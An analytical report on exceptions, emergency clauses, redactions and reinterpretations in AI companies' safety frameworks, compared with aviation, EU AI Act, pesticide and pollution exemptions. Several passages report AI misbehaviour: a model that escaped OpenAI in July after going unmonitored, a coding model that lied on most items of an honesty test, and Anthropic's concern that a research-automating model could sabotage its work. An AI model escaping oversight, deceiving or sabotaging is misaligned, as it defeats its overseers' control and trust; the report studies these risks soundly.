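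One of the older standards concerned cockpit warnings. Newer aircraft have a system that ranks alerts to help pilots decide what to do first. Boeing had persuaded the FAA that meeting the current alerting rule in full would be impractical for the MAX. On both flights the pilots faced several alarms at once, and American accident investigators later found that Boeing had not adequately considered how this would affect their response. The older standard may have made the emergency harder to understand, but it was not the main cause, because a modern alerting system would not have corrected the design of MCAS.

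In December 2020 Congress tried to end this exception. After two years, the FAA could no longer approve an airliner without a modern alerting system. This left Boeing time to finish two more versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, under the old standard. In July 2022, with neither version ready, Boeing's chief executive said the company might cancel the MAX 10 if it had to redesign the cockpit. Supporters of an extension argued that pilots who switched between versions with different alerts could become confused. Relatives of the crash victims opposed an extension.

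That December, days before the deadline, Congress exempted both versions, along with any other aircraft whose makers had applied for approval before the 2020 law. In return, Boeing had to add two safety features: another source of data to check the sensors that had failed, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and speed warnings. It had to install these on the MAX 10 and, within three years of that version's approval, on every MAX already in service, which would otherwise have kept its old cockpit.

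## Exceptions for emergencies and for competitors' behaviour

Some exceptions depend on events outside a company's or a government's control, such as a flood, a terrorist threat or a reckless competitor. In its first safety framework, from September 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case in which a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defense. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments.

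### From emergency clause to general condition

Anthropic replaced this clause with a much broader one in October 2024. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, traces the change. The new clause applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It no longer had to consult a government. Instead, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

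The clause was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it. Anthropic had described its framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say that many people took the commitment to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy had always warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers had no similar ones, but concedes that it was easy to get a different impression.

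Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Under this version, Anthropic plans to keep some safeguards whatever other developers do, including its existing ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons. It recommends other safeguards to the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, but won't promise to adopt them on its own.

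According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors were less careful. Its new policy starts from weaker safeguards and adds the strictest only if competitors adopt them too or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic knows little about its competitors. In that case, the old clause kept the strict safeguards in place because Anthropic needed a reason to lower them, while the new policy leaves out the stricter commitments until Anthropic has evidence about competitors.

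### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern only "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research is a plausible cause.

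- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it does.
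- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all build highly capable models in the same month, and only one of the competitors is careful. Anthropic has no lead, and not every competitor is careful, so neither promise to delay applies. A close race with at least one careless company is probably the most dangerous of these situations, and it may well be the most likely. The policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, which leaves the decision to the company.

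Anthropic has a separate procedure for decisions that rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. If the baseline is what competitors have already released, a company can accept a dangerous model on the grounds that similar ones exist. Normally Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

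When Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors'. It must explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits the company expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The approval rule is a real check because two bodies that don't run the company day to day can refuse approval. But the policy doesn't say who decides whether marginal risk played a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on interpretation. Executives who expected a refusal could try to avoid the rule by presenting the decision as resting mainly on the model's own safeguards.

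### What other companies allow themselves

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause on competitors to its Preparedness Framework. Under the clause, section 4.3, OpenAI can adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to show that they are.

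OpenAI's clause on competitors' behaviour allows the company to weaken its safeguards but not to drop them. This is narrower than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. The clause had little practical importance at the Critical level until OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026.

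OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were in 2024, since Anthropic could act when a competitor was only about to pass a threshold. OpenAI is less strict about who decides. Its leadership makes the final decision and can act without its internal Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse that decision.

OpenAI's framework also lets competitors influence its safeguards in a less visible way. When the advisory group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". A careless release by a competitor could therefore make weaker safeguards seem sufficient, without anyone invoking section 4.3 or telling the public.

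The separate framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with the law has no clause on competitors' safeguards. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce them. Section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework would therefore be a poor defense if a regulator accused OpenAI of breaking the compliance framework. Section 4.3 may also change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

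Williams and colleagues found at least four more companies whose frameworks explicitly or implicitly take competitors into account. The table gives the date of each version.

| Company | How competitors affect its safeguards | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The strictest commitments apply only if it has a clear lead or all competitors are careful | Board and trust must approve decisions that rest largely on marginal risk |
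| OpenAI, April 2025 | May weaken safeguards if a competitor has a dangerous model without comparable ones | No meaningful increase in severe risk; public notice; more protection than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust security if public models with weaker security are about as capable | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without it | None |
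| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | None |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, which may include other models | None |

Google DeepMind suggested in an earlier version of its safety policy that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but still says that certain safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry uses them.

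Meta's clause is a scope exclusion, because the comparison is part of the definition of a dangerous model. Suppose two companies each have a model that could help terrorists carry out the same attack. Terrorists who lacked one model could use the other, so neither counts as critical under the definition.

Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that its own precautions would not have saved the worker. Some courts would still hold every operator liable, and a company that weakened its safeguards because a competitor had done so might be held liable too.

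### Testing the companies' argument

Only Anthropic and OpenAI give a detailed justification for adjusting their safeguards to those of competitors. Their reasoning, together with the commercial pressure behind it, depends on four premises:

1. A competitor has an equally capable model.
2. The competitor's safeguards are weaker.
3. Matching them would add little to the total risk.
4. Keeping stronger safeguards would make the company fall behind, which has costs of its own.

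Companies have trouble determining how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company knows much less about a competitor's model. Competitors sometimes test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. If it overestimates a competitor's model, it could lower its own safeguards without good reason.

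Safeguards are even harder to compare than capabilities. A company may keep some safeguards secret so that attackers can't study them, and an outsider who talks to a model sees only part of what protects it. Two companies can also achieve similar protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their safeguards work.

The comparison is easier with open-weight models because anyone can download and test them. The EU's Code of Practice appears to let companies use open-weight models as a baseline when deciding how well to protect a model from theft. It is less clear whether they may use competitors as a baseline for other safeguards.

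The third premise depends on how people would misuse the models. Suppose that 100 people want help with a weapon and all try Company A's well-known model first. A's safeguards stop 90 of them. Company B has an equally capable model with no safeguards. If all 90 switch to B, all 100 get help and A's safeguards achieve nothing. But if only 30 of them know about B and take the trouble to switch, 40 people get help. If A then dropped its safeguards, the number would rise to 100. Dropping them might also help people who already use B, because two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone.

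The premise is harder to defend for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes encourages delusions or gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so a second careless company harms additional people. The risk of losing control of a model also increases with each careless company. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, two such models have a chance of almost 2%, assuming the risks are independent. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

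Small increases in risk also accumulate. If ten companies each make one decision that raises the total risk by 5%, the total rises by about 63%, although each company can truthfully call its contribution small. A single careless company could cause a sudden drop in safeguards if all the others adjusted to it at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor slows this process, but companies would still be measuring their safeguards against those of the least careful company.

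Marginal risk can still be a useful measure. It is often easier to estimate than the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe, and other industries use it. One principle in European transport requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The state of the art is a good baseline, unlike the practices of an AI company's least careful competitor. A company can also choose a fixed baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for instance, is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's later release doesn't change it.

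The fourth premise is partly about money, since safeguards are expensive and take time to build. Anthropic argues separately that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. But any company can believe it is one of the careful ones. A strong safety record can also attract customers and staff, which reduces what a company loses by staying cautious.

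OpenAI's two-week training pause in summer 2026 is some evidence that a leading company can slow down on its own. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures and did not make them conditional on what competitors did. But the pause was short and followed a public embarrassment, so it doesn't show that a company could stop for a year.

### Anthropic's reply and an outside assessment

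Anthropic describes the problem as a collective action problem. Safeguards up to ASL-3 proved practical for one company, but it says the stricter ones in its old policy might be impossible without help from governments and other developers. It cites a report by the research institute RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that test results showing danger would persuade governments to act. But the results of its biological risk tests were too ambiguous to make a strong public case, and the political climate turned against regulation.

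This argument supports admitting that a promise is unrealistic more than it supports weakening the promise in advance. In July 2026 Anthropic still wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic could have kept the promise and waited to see whether a pause was impossible.

Williams and Freund, who also worked on the GovAI analysis, disliked the new version at first but later became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If the promise had stayed in the policy, the company would have had a reason to invoke the footnote and argue that its contribution to the risk was small, even if it wasn't. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They preferred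 an honest statement of what the company would do, particularly since Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards and began to explain its decisions in Risk Reports.

Williams and Freund still worried that a report admitting high risk while defending a release would be a weaker signal of danger than a public pause. They also worried that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without copying the new reports. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. And if only collective action can solve the problem, they argued, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had.

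OpenAI has since made a similar appeal in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls for "collective action among frontier labs" combined with government intervention to keep safety in step with capabilities. If governments imposed the same minimum safety requirements on every developer, companies would have less need for a clause on competitors' behaviour.

### Emergency clauses in the EU AI Act

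Unlike the companies' clauses, the emergency clauses in the EU AI Act let an outside authority refuse an exemption. Article 46 covers high-risk systems that have not completed their conformity assessment. The national authority that enforces the act can authorize such a system for a limited period, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. For example, it could let a fire service use new software to rank emergency calls after an earthquake. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the act's substantive requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. The developer must then finish the assessment without undue delay.

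The authority has to tell the Commission and the other EU countries about the authorization, and they have 15 days to object. If nobody objects, the authorization stands. If a country objects, or if the Commission thinks the authorization breaks EU law, the Commission investigates and decides. If the Commission finds the authorization unjustified, the national authority must withdraw it.

In an urgent case, such as an imminent threat to life, the police and civil protection services may start using the system without prior authorization. They must request it during or after the use "without undue delay", but the act sets no limit in hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results.

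Article 46 has little practical use until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Even then, it may save less time than it seems to, because developers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the listed uses. A developer whose system already meets the requirements should be able to finish the paperwork quickly.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans the police from using facial recognition and similar technology to identify people in public places in real time, with exceptions for purposes such as finding an abducted child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating someone suspected of a listed serious crime. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. The police must also obtain authorization for each use from a court or an independent authority.

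If a child has just disappeared at a railway station, the police can switch on the cameras' recognition software without authorization, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. Some duties still apply in an emergency, such as assessing the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but the police can register the system in an EU database later.

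The 24-hour limit applies to the request, and the act sets no deadline for the court's answer. A three-hour search may be over before a judge sees the file, and deleting the results can't undo a wrongful stop. Still, the police know that a court will examine their reasons and that they will lose the results if those reasons are poor. A company that weakens its safeguards because of a competitor faces no comparable penalty under its own policy if it misjudged the competitor.

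### Pesticide emergencies that return every year

An outside authority may not be enough if it repeatedly grants the same exception. In 2018 the EU banned all outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. EU law lets a national government authorize a banned pesticide for up to 120 days when crops face a danger that cannot be contained "by any other reasonable means". The campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe counted 236 such authorizations for 14 banned substances over four years, almost half of them for neonicotinoids.

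Many of these authorizations protected sugar beet from a virus that aphids spread. The virus helped cut France's beet harvest by roughly 30% in 2020. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority reviewed 17 neonicotinoid authorizations for sugar beet in 11 countries and found all of them justified, because farmers had no adequate alternative or because aphids might become resistant to the alternatives.

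But farmers coated seeds with the insecticides, and they plant those seeds before anyone knows how many aphids will arrive that year. That makes the treatment a routine precaution against a recurring problem. If the ordinary rule is unworkable, legislators can change it openly or give farmers a fixed period to find a substitute. Repeated emergency permission leaves the rule unchanged, sets no deadline for finding a substitute, and weakens the incentive to look for one.

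In 2020, the Commission prohibited Lithuania and Romania from repeating some of their authorizations. The EU's Court of Justice set a broader limit in January 2023, in case C-162/21. Pesticide Action Network Europe and others had challenged six emergency authorizations that Belgium issued in 2018 for products containing two of the banned neonicotinoids. The court held that a government can't use the emergency clause to allow pesticide-treated seeds that the EU has expressly banned. Within days, France dropped its plan to allow neonicotinoids on sugar beet that spring.

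The ruling came more than four years after authorizations that could each last at most 120 days. Judicial review can stop a government from repeating an exception, but it's often too slow to prevent the first use. The ruling also left the emergency clause available for other pesticides.

The United States has had the same difficulty. In an emergency, the EPA can exempt state and federal agencies from the normal approval rules for pesticides. Its regulations define an emergency as an urgent, "non-routine" situation. In a crisis, a state can notify the EPA and then allow a use on its own authority for up to 15 days. If it applies for a longer exemption during that time, the use can continue until the EPA decides.

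Some of these emergency exemptions became routine. In 2019 the EPA allowed the insecticide sulfoxaflor on cotton or sorghum in 11 states. According to the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, ten of those states had received the exemption for at least four years in a row. Since 2006, EPA rules have made certain exemptions easier to repeat by letting states certify in the second and third years that the emergency continues, without preparing a full new application.

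The EPA sometimes has a legitimate reason to repeat an exemption, because it may need years to review a new use of a pesticide while an insect is already destroying the crop. In July 2019 it approved sulfoxaflor for both crops through its ordinary process. But its inspector general had reported in 2018 that the agency had no measures to show how well the emergency process protected health and the environment.

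### Pollution when a plant breaks down

Factories and refineries often emit more pollution than their permits allow when they start up, shut down or malfunction. American regulators have long treated these periods leniently, partly for technical reasons. Some pollution controls don't work until equipment is hot, and a refinery may have to burn off gas quickly to prevent an explosion. In Texas, an operator can avoid a fine for an unplanned release by reporting it and showing, among other things, that it was unavoidable.

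Zirogiannis, Hollingsworth and Konisky used Texas's reports to measure this pollution in *Understanding Excess Emissions from Industrial Facilities* (2018). They found that it often amounted to a substantial share of a plant's routine emissions, and estimated that it caused about $150 million in health damage in the state each year. A later study by the same economists attributed about 35 deaths a year among elderly Texans to these emissions.

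Most releases were small. The largest 5% or so accounted for the great majority of the excess pollution, and a few plants emitted most of it. This suggests that many breakdowns were ordinary accidents of the kind the exception was meant for, but also that regulators could have prevented much of the harm by concentrating on a few operators. Two campaign groups, the Environmental Integrity Project and Environment Texas, calculated that the state imposed penalties for fewer than 3% of the 24,839 breakdowns and maintenance events that companies reported from 2011 to 2016.

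An operator that expects to be excused for breakdowns has less reason to spend money on spare equipment or maintenance, so the exception can make breakdowns more common. In 2008 a federal appeals court struck down a national exemption from limits on toxic pollutants during start-ups, shutdowns and malfunctions, because Congress had required those limits to apply continuously.

The Texas reports were detailed enough for economists to see which plants had repeated breakdowns and how much each one released. An AI law that excused violations caused by a model's unexpected behavior would need similar records. A regulator that only counted how often developers used the excuse could conclude that the excuse was mostly harmless and overlook the few incidents that did most of the damage.

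## Exceptions made by interpretation, redaction and amendment

A company can narrow a commitment without writing an exception into it. Suppose the city in the kitchen example let each restaurant owner decide what counts as a kitchen, black out parts of the safety report and rewrite the rule whenever they got a new oven. The rule would have no exemptions, but owners could still avoid most of it. AI companies have similar powers over their own safety frameworks, and some AI laws leave them similar discretion.

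### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment of such models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) did not claim that the company had met that standard. It acknowledged that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use was not immediate enough to prevent harm, and so would not be adequate for a formal report on these safeguards. Instead, OpenAI argued that the requirement didn't apply. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were meant to be required only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex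 lacked this ability.

The disputed wording is in a table. One column describes the risk from a model with High cyber capability, and the next lists the safeguards it needs. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the risk column, but the safeguards column contains no such condition.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, which had taken effect in January. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the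 law.

OpenAI's argument about purpose is reasonable, because a safeguard is normally meant to address the risk listed beside it, and part of that risk depends on autonomy. Another table in the framework also links a report on misalignment safeguards to long-range autonomy. But OpenAI's reading moves a condition from one column to another, and the company announced this reading on the day it released the model that benefited from it.

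Even on that reading, OpenAI needed good evidence that the model lacked autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes and expert judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The system card reports that US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex still finding new results after tens of hours of work on cyber tasks. That falls short of planning and running an attack alone, but it gives little reassurance that the model lacks autonomy.

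OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties differently. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, and this led to safeguards against misuse by customers. For autonomy, it was less cautious and relied on having no evidence yet that the model had the ability, which spared it the stricter safeguards on its own use of the model.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September it served OpenAI with a subpoena over the break-in at Hugging Face and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued OpenAI in November, and the first page of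 the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. Because the suit focuses on the July break-in, it may never resolve what the disputed wording meant in February.

OpenAI promised to clarify its intended meaning in a future version. In August it announced a rewrite of the whole framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). According to Constantin, the chief scientist said that the model that escaped in July had not been monitored because OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities. The same mistake could defeat any safeguard that applies only after a company decides that a model has a dangerous ability.

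Under version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic would follow the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive wherever the policy was "unintentionally ambiguous", and then try to clarify the wording in the next update. Although this is sensible for running a company, it is a poor way to settle a legal dispute. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, so that nobody gains from careless drafting. SB 53 has no comparable rule for safety frameworks.

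### Whether an update needs a new evaluation

In its safety framework, Google promises a new evaluation when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

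That comparison exaggerates the effect of the update, because the earlier version of Deep Think had already scored 45.1%. The puzzles also don't measure dangerous abilities. Still, a score that nearly doubles in three months looks like a material increase in performance.

When the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. This suggests that Google tested the update, but the company gave outsiders no results to check.

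A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card and presented it as the improved model behind Deep Think's new results. Users therefore seem to have had access to a new model for seven days while Google pointed to an evaluation of its predecessor. The delay was short, but if a company can describe a new model as a mode of an old one, it can decide when its duty to publish begins.

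A numerical threshold leaves less room for interpretation, but a company can still dispute which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit did not cover a coding model. Gallagher replies that coding agents often act more independently than chatbots, which makes a tendency to deceive more worrying.

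Companies can be under strong pressure to make such judgments in their own favor. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. An outsider would find it hard to tell, because a self-serving judgment can look the same as an honest one in a published report.

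### When a developer decides its system isn't high-risk

The EU AI Act gives developers a similar decision to make. It lists uses of AI that are normally high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and education. But under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. The system must also do one of the following:

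- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

A system that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate things like their performance or behavior, is always high-risk.

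For example, software that converts job applications to a standard format performs a narrow procedural task. Software that ranks applicants is profiling them, so it can't use the exemption. A tool that highlights the "most relevant" parts of each résumé is harder to classify. The seller could call the highlighting preparation for a recruiter's decision, but the recruiter might read only the highlighted parts.

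The developer makes this judgment without prior approval. It must document its reasons before selling the system and show them to a regulator on request. The regulator can overrule the developer and can fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

The exemption saves work on tools that do little harm, and reviewing every such tool in advance could overwhelm regulators. But even a well-intentioned developer may not know whether a tool is high-risk. In a 2023 study based on drafts of the act, Germany's appliedAI Institute assessed 106 business uses of AI. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not clearly classify the other 40%. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with practical examples.

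As proposed, the Omnibus could have made the exemption much harder to monitor. The original act still requires developers that use Article 6(3) to register their systems in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement to reduce paperwork. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this would reduce accountability and encourage companies to claim the exemption. Legislators kept the requirement, so regulators can find out who has claimed the exemption, though they must choose which claims to check. The Omnibus mainly affected Article 6(3) by postponing the high-risk duties that the article lets developers avoid.

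### Changes that a company calls "material"

SB 53 also relies on companies to judge whether a change is large enough to trigger its publication requirements. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" model. If a large developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law sets no measurable threshold for either term. But it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so outsiders can compare that explanation with what the company later does.

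Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company's legal department decides which updates the framework needs. "Material" updates go to two boards or board committees for oversight, and OpenAI publishes the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. Updates that the company considers immaterial don't require either step.

The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to update its report on a model if it has reason to think that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. OpenAI repeats this duty in its framework and promises to consider an update for its most capable models every six months. It makes exceptions if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception avoids work on a report that will soon be out of date, but planned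 releases can be delayed, and customers may keep using the older model.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a company improves a model by 4% every month and considers each change immaterial. After a year the model is about 60% better, though no single update required a new report. The company can largely avoid this problem by comparing each version with the last one it fully tested.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework used that approach, requiring full testing when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through it. One trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. The other was six months of accumulated improvements in training and use. Anthropic used a fixed period because it had no good way to measure those improvements, and the fixed period also made this trigger harder to dispute.

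### What the public may read

Under SB 53, a developer can redact a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Anthropic's policy on its Risk Reports lists grounds for redaction but lets the company withhold passages for other reasons too. SB 53 also leaves the initial decision to the company, but the Attorney General could later demand the missing text and dispute whether removing it was necessary. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter, because the AI Office receives frameworks and model reports without redactions, except those that national security laws require.

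Some redactions clearly protect the public. A report on biological risks might include the questions that got past a model's filters, which an attacker could use. The same report might also include executives' reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Publishing those reasons would rarely help an attacker, but it could embarrass the company or reveal its plans to competitors. Readers can't tell from a blacked-out passage which kind of information it contains.

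An outside reviewer can help with this problem. When Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risks in October 2025, it gave METR the unredacted version and let it comment publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate. Most readers don't have that access. Under version 2.2, even most Anthropic staff were to receive summaries of the company's safety reports without the most sensitive information, and only a smaller group would see nearly complete versions.

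Disclosure rules for oil and gas wells show how widely companies can use a trade-secret exception. Many American states require operators to disclose the chemicals they pump underground to fracture rock, often through a public website called FracFocus. In 2015 the EPA analyzed more than 39,000 disclosures from the site. Operators had withheld only about 11% of ingredient records as confidential, but more than 70% of the disclosures had at least one ingredient withheld. A low rate of redaction can therefore leave most documents incomplete, and the withheld item may be the one a reader most needs.

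### Changing a standard just before it applies

Anthropic amended its framework on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect a model's weights from theft by most attackers, including the company's own employees. The previous version of the framework explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee secretly working for a capable foreign government.

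Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders from the standard, which Anthropic defined as people who have continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered "basic" insiders, who have no such access, but no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For biological weapons, it was mainly concerned that many people would get a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It also said that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, so they didn't significantly affect the risk. For models that automate AI research, it was more worried that the model itself would sabotage the company's work.

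Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, criticized the change the day after the release. He argued that Anthropic had quietly lowered its requirements just before it had to meet them. He also questioned whether the change was small, because Anthropic had not revealed how many employees could get access to systems that process weights, and they might be a large share of the technical staff. He was less worried about theft of that model than about what the change implied for later commitments, which would be harder to meet.

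Anthropic's reasoning about biology is only partly convincing. A jailbreak is probably the easier route for most attackers, and Anthropic can fix one after discovering it. But a single employee who copied the weights and posted them online could give everyone permanent access to an unguarded model. Few employees could do this, which makes a leak less likely but doesn't reduce the harm it would cause. The timing of the change doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard, but it makes it hard to tell whether the company changed the standard because it had learned something about the risk or about its own readiness.

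The amendment went through the policy's process for changes. The board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic had to publish the new version before it took effect. But the policy set no minimum notice period, so outsiders might have no time to comment.

Critics could also see exactly what Anthropic had changed, because its policy had listed the attackers it did and did not plan to stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, recommended that OpenAI publish such a list and cited Anthropic's policy as the inspiration. A company that never specifies which attackers it will stop can lower its ambitions without amending its policy, so if critics punish only visible retreats, companies will have a reason to make vaguer promises.

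A company can also keep its detailed promises in a voluntary policy that the state cannot enforce. Gallagher notes that Anthropic published a separate compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect, and describes it as much thinner than the voluntary policy because it defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic could then drop its implied promise to pause from version 3 of the voluntary policy without changing the framework that the state can enforce.

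### What the frameworks commit companies to do

Two studies from 2025 tried to establish what safety frameworks require, given all this discretion. In one, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria covering how companies identify, analyze, reduce and govern risk. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements, so others can check individual judgments.

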